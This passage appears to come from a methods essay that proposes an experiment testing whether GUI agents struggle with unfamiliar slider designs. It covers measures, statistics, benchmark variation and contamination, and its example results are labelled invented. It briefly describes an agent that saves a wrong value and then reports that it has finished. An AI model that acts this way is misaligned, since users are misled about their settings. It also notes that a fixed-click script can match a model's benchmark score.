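The researchers also need to check that the versions are equally hard to operate. Guan and colleagues distinguish the difficulty they intended from the difficulty of the finished page, which they measure by replaying a person's recorded actions and extracting 24 features, such as target size and spacing. The same measurements would show whether the leaf is a smaller target than the handle. The researchers could also test pointing alone by asking agents to click "the dark leaf" or "the round handle". If agents click the leaf as reliably as the handle, it is no harder to see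 or hit.

A fifth version misleadingly looks like a dropdown menu showing the number 40, with a small arrow where the handle would be. Clicking it opens nothing, and the user has to drag the arrow sideways. The leaves give an agent little idea of what the control does, whereas the dropdown gives it the wrong idea. Dubey and colleagues made the same distinction in their game. People finished it in an average of 1.8 minutes with normal pictures, 4.3 with plain blocks, and 6.1 with misleading pictures, such as fire in place of a ladder.

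### The accessibility tree and a human group

Agents attempt each version in two conditions. In one they work from pixels alone, and in the other they also receive the control's entry in the accessibility tree, which reads "slider, Threshold, 40".

The two conditions should differ only in this information. In ComponentBench, the way of acting also differed, so either difference could explain a gap in scores. In the new experiment, the agent always receives the screenshot and acts by coordinates. The tree entry leaves out the control's position because knowing it would help the agent aim.

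The page's code must not reveal the answer either. Guan and colleagues keep the target values and success rules out of everything the agent can read, and they remove labels that exist only for testing. In this test, an internal name such as "drag-down-control" could reveal the rule.

Testing people as well shows whether the strange versions are hard for everyone. Each person should see only one version, because someone who has worked out the leaves will remember them. Dubey and colleagues recruited 120 people for each version of their game and let each person play only once. An agent can attempt every version of the same task, as long as the researchers clear its memory between runs. People and agents should also get the same cues. For example, if the mouse pointer changes shape over the handle, the agent's screenshots must show the change.

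### What to measure

Success alone would hide most of what the researchers want to know, so they record five things.

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Naming the function | The agent chooses what the control does from a fixed list before it acts |
| First action | The log shows whether the agent first dragged, clicked, typed or did something else |
| Steps to discovery | The researchers count the actions up to the first one that changes the number |
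| Committed success | A program checks that the saved value is between 68 and 72 and that nothing else changed |
| Harmful commit | The log shows that the agent pressed Apply with a wrong value |

*Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what an agent sees with multiple-choice questions whose options were shuffled, so a program can score the answers without another model's judgment. However, a list of options that includes "sets a number" gives the agent a hint about the control's function. Researchers should therefore ask the agent to name the function in separate runs, so that the question can't affect how it operates the control.

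The agent's first action is the clearest evidence of how a control's appearance affects it, because the agent hasn't yet seen how the control responds. The number of steps it then takes to discover how the control works measures how well it learns. If an agent never changes the control's value, the researchers should record that it reached the step limit. Leaving those runs out would make the hardest controls look easier than they are, because the average would include only the runs in which the agent worked out the control.

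The test needs to measure harmful commits separately from the success rate. Two agents might both succeed 65% of the time, but when they fail, one runs out of steps while the other saves the wrong threshold and reports that it has finished.

### Telling the agent how the control works

The researchers repeat every version with an explanation of the control, to tell whether an agent fails because it doesn't know how the control works or because it can't operate it. For the leaves with the familiar behaviour, the explanation might read: "Drag the dark leaf to the right. Every four pixels raises the number by one." The ordinary slider comes with an equally long explanation, in case extra text helps by itself.

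Suppose the results with pixels alone are as follows. These numbers, like the other results for the proposed experiment, are invented.

| Version | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary slider | 85% | 87% |
| Leaves, dragged sideways | 65% | 86% |

The explanation shrinks the gap from 20 points to 1, so the agent could operate the leaves but hadn't known how. If it had reached only 68% on the leaves with the explanation, a gap of 19 points would remain. The problem would then be mostly execution, such as repeatedly missing the leaf when trying to drag it.

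A shorter hint, such as "The leaves are a slider", can narrow the cause further by naming the control without explaining how to move it. If the agent then succeeds, it only needed help recognising the control. The same hint shouldn't help with the slider that the user drags down, since the agent already recognises that slider but has the wrong rule for it.

### How much of the loss comes from visual inference?

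The next comparison uses the familiar behaviour throughout, without explanations, and changes only the look.

| Input | Ordinary slider | Leaves, dragged sideways | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels alone | 85% | 65% | 20 points |
| With the accessibility tree | 88% | 84% | 4 points |

Since the tree identifies the leaves as a slider, the remaining 4-point loss presumably has another cause, such as trouble grabbing the leaf. If that cause also accounts for 4 points of the 20-point loss in the pixel condition, the other 16 points come from having to infer the control's function from its appearance.

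This calculation assumes that the other difficulties affect the agent equally in both conditions, and that the agent uses the information in the tree. The second assumption may be false. Zhang, Chen and colleagues made the page's structure contradict the screenshot. In one example, a control was labeled "Reservations" on the screen but "Budget Truck" in the page's code. GPT-5.4 read such controls correctly 93% of the time from the screenshot alone, yet it followed the altered text in 55% of the conflicts. When the conflict involved icons or widget types, the more capable models mostly followed the screenshot.

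An agent might therefore read the word "slider" in the tree and still treat the leaves as decoration. Some of the 4-point loss would then also come from a failure of visual inference, and 16 points would underestimate the loss from that failure. The researchers can check this by giving the ordinary slider a false role, such as "button". If the agent drags it anyway, it is probably relying on the picture more than the role.

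The odds of success also fall more with pixels alone than with the tree, by a factor of 3.1 compared with 1.4. Odds are a useful check here because differences in percentage points can mislead when the starting scores differ.

### Is the loss larger than chance?

The same agent attempts each task with both looks, so the researchers can compare the results in pairs. Suppose the experiment has 400 tasks, which differ in the starting number, the target number and the design of the unfamiliar control.

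| | Leaves: success | Leaves: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Slider: success | 280 | 60 |
| Slider: failure | 20 | 40 |

The agent succeeds on 340 of 400 tasks with the familiar look and 300 with the unfamiliar one, a net loss of 10 percentage points. The outcome differs between the two looks on 80 tasks, so the flip rate is 20%.

McNemar's test uses only the 80 pairs that changed. If the look made no difference, each of them would be equally likely to change in either direction, so about 40 should get worse and 40 should get better. The test measures how far the results are from that even split:

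(|60 − 20| − 1)² / (60 + 20) = 39² / 80 ≈ 19

Subtracting 1 is a small correction for working with whole numbers. A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, and a value of 19 would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 experiments. Wang and colleagues used this form of the test for their restyled pages and switched to an exact calculation when fewer than 25 pairs had changed.

The flip rate can't replace this test, because it would also be 20% if 42 tasks got worse and 38 improved, even though McNemar's statistic would then be only 0.1. The researchers also need to run the ordinary slider twice to measure how many outcomes change between identical runs. If as many change as in ComponentBench, the new look might account for only a few percentage points of a 20% flip rate.

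### Why the test needs many designs

McNemar's test treats the 400 pairs as independent. They aren't if many tasks share a design, because one confusing cluster of leaves could cause most of the failures. Suppose the true loss averages 10 points, with a standard deviation of 15 points between designs. The researchers could divide the 400 tasks among designs in different ways.

| Designs | Tasks per design | Approximate 95% interval for the average loss |
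|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | −5 to 25 points |
| 40 | 10 | 4 to 16 points |

McNemar's statistic could be 19 with either 4 designs or 40. But with 4, the researchers couldn't rule out that unfamiliar looks make no difference on average and that the designs they drew happened to be hard. Spreading the same number of runs across 40 designs gives a much more useful answer.

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends a hierarchical bootstrap. A bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the collected results, with replacement, and recalculates the score each time. The spread of those scores shows how uncertain the original score is. The hierarchical version resamples every level that could have turned out differently, such as the tasks, the appearance of the app and the repeated attempts.

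In their simulations, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 17% of the time when computed by resampling repeated attempts alone. Resampling the app's configurations as well raised this to 56%, and adding the task templates raised it to 95%.

Researchers would have to change D'Oro and colleagues' method for this experiment by resampling the widget designs, because the experiment is meant to support a conclusion about unfamiliar controls in general. D'Oro and colleagues never resample the apps in their benchmark, which is reasonable for a score on those particular apps. Without resampling, the interval in the widget experiment would apply only to the 40 designs the researchers made.

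They also recommend the Wilson interval for small numbers of attempts. If an agent fails all three attempts at a task, the simplest textbook formula gives an interval of 0% to 0% for its success rate, as if three failures proved that it could never succeed. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 56%, which describes the evidence much more fairly.

### Preventing success without understanding

D'Oro and colleagues also show that an agent can score well on a fixed test without understanding anything. They recorded successful runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and wrote a script of about one megabyte that repeated the same clicks and keystrokes regardless of what was on the screen. On OSWorld, the script scored 71.1% and the model 70.6%. They then made the same comparison on DigiWorld, their own set of 15 phone apps, which varies the data, the theme and the starting screen. There the model scored 45.7% and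 the script 6.9%.

If the number in the threshold experiment always started at 40 and the target were always 70, a script could succeed every time by dragging 120 pixels from the same point. The starting number, the target and the control's position therefore have to vary between tasks but stay the same within each matched pair. Before testing, a program should also confirm that each task is possible and not already complete, as D'Oro and colleagues do for DigiWorld.

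The score should be the chance of success in a single run, because a real user can't discard the runs that saved the wrong threshold. The agent can still try several actions within that run, as a user would expect. Some benchmarks instead report pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of *k* separate runs succeeds. An agent with a 30% chance of success per run would score 83% with five runs.

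The experiment would be practical. Running 400 tasks in five versions, with two kinds of input, and with and without an explanation, would take 8,000 runs per model. D'Oro and colleagues did a similar number, 7,740 per model, and estimate that this takes a few hours when many runs are done in parallel.

### How new is a new control?

The researchers also need a measure of novelty that doesn't depend on how the agents perform. If they called a control novel because agents failed on it, the conclusion would be circular. One option is to show each control to people who won't take part in the main experiment and ask how they would operate it. If 48 out of 50 say they would drag the slider sideways but only 6 say the same about the leaves, the leaves are clearly less conventional.

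An even better test would use designs at several levels of novelty, as Gao did with visual cues. The leaves might first replace only the handle, then half the track, and finally the whole control. If familiarity matters, agents should succeed less often as fewer people recognise the control. A steady decline would be more convincing than a difference between one ordinary slider and one cluster of leaves.

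These ratings don't show how often a model saw similar controls in training. A search for similar images on the public web can give a rough estimate, but developers rarely publish everything they train on. The safest course is to design the controls after the model's release, keep them private until the tests are over and replace them once they have been published.

An AI model asked to invent a strange control may well produce a variation on something in its training data. Human designers, or a program that combines shapes and movement rules at random, would reduce this risk. Guan and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in ComponentBench, since building it with AI models may have left regularities specific to those models. They also didn't check exhaustively for contamination, meaning test material that a model has already seen.

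The researchers could test the effect of exposure directly by training an openly available model on 20 of the unfamiliar designs and then testing it on all 40. If it improved only on the 20 it was trained on, it would have learned them case by case. If it improved almost as much on the other 20, it would have learned something more general about working out unfamiliar controls.

### What the results would mean

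The combination of look and behaviour gives one particularly informative prediction. Suppose that agents working from pixels alone, without an explanation, get these results:

| | Dragged sideways | Dragged down |
|---|---|---|
| Slider | 85% | 40% |
| Leaves | 65% | 50% |

The ordinary-looking slider is harder here than the leaves that the user drags down. If strangeness simply made every task harder, the leaves would be the hardest, because both their appearance and the direction of the drag are unusual. The slider may be harder because its appearance leads agents to drag it sideways, while the leaves make them more willing to experiment. We could check this in the log of first actions and steps to discovery.

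Other patterns would point to different explanations.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The unfamiliar look causes a large loss with pixels but a small one with the tree, an explanation removes the loss, and people lose much less | Agents depend on a conventional look to recognise controls |
| The loss is equally large with pixels and with the tree | The new look causes some other problem, or the agents ignore the tree |
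| The loss remains after a full explanation | The agents can't carry out the action reliably |
| Only the unfamiliar behaviour causes a loss | The agents recognise the control but don't discover its new rule |
| The misleading look causes a loss but the leaves don't | The agents can manage without familiar cues but trust false ones |
| People lose as much as agents | The design withholds information that anyone would need |

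In the last case, agents would still depend on convention, but no more than people do, so a designer could reasonably blame the control instead of the agent.

The explanation would be wrong, at least for the agents and controls tested, if unfamiliar looks and behaviours made almost no difference when agents worked from pixels alone. Agents would choose a suitable first action about as often for the leaves as for the slider, discover the downward drag after one or two attempts and rarely save a wrong value. This result would count as a refutation only if the human ratings confirmed that the designs were unfamiliar. The tasks would also have to be hard enough to reveal a loss, as shown by a success rate well below 100% on the ordinary slider or by some other sign.

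A loss that isn't statistically significant would not be enough to rule out dependence on conventional design. With 40 designs, a measured loss of 1 point would have a confidence interval of roughly −5 to 7 points, which is still consistent with a modest effect. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many designs and tasks. If the interval then ran from −2 to 4 points, the researchers could reasonably conclude that unfamiliar design explains little of these agents' unreliability, and look to precision, timing or the number of steps instead.
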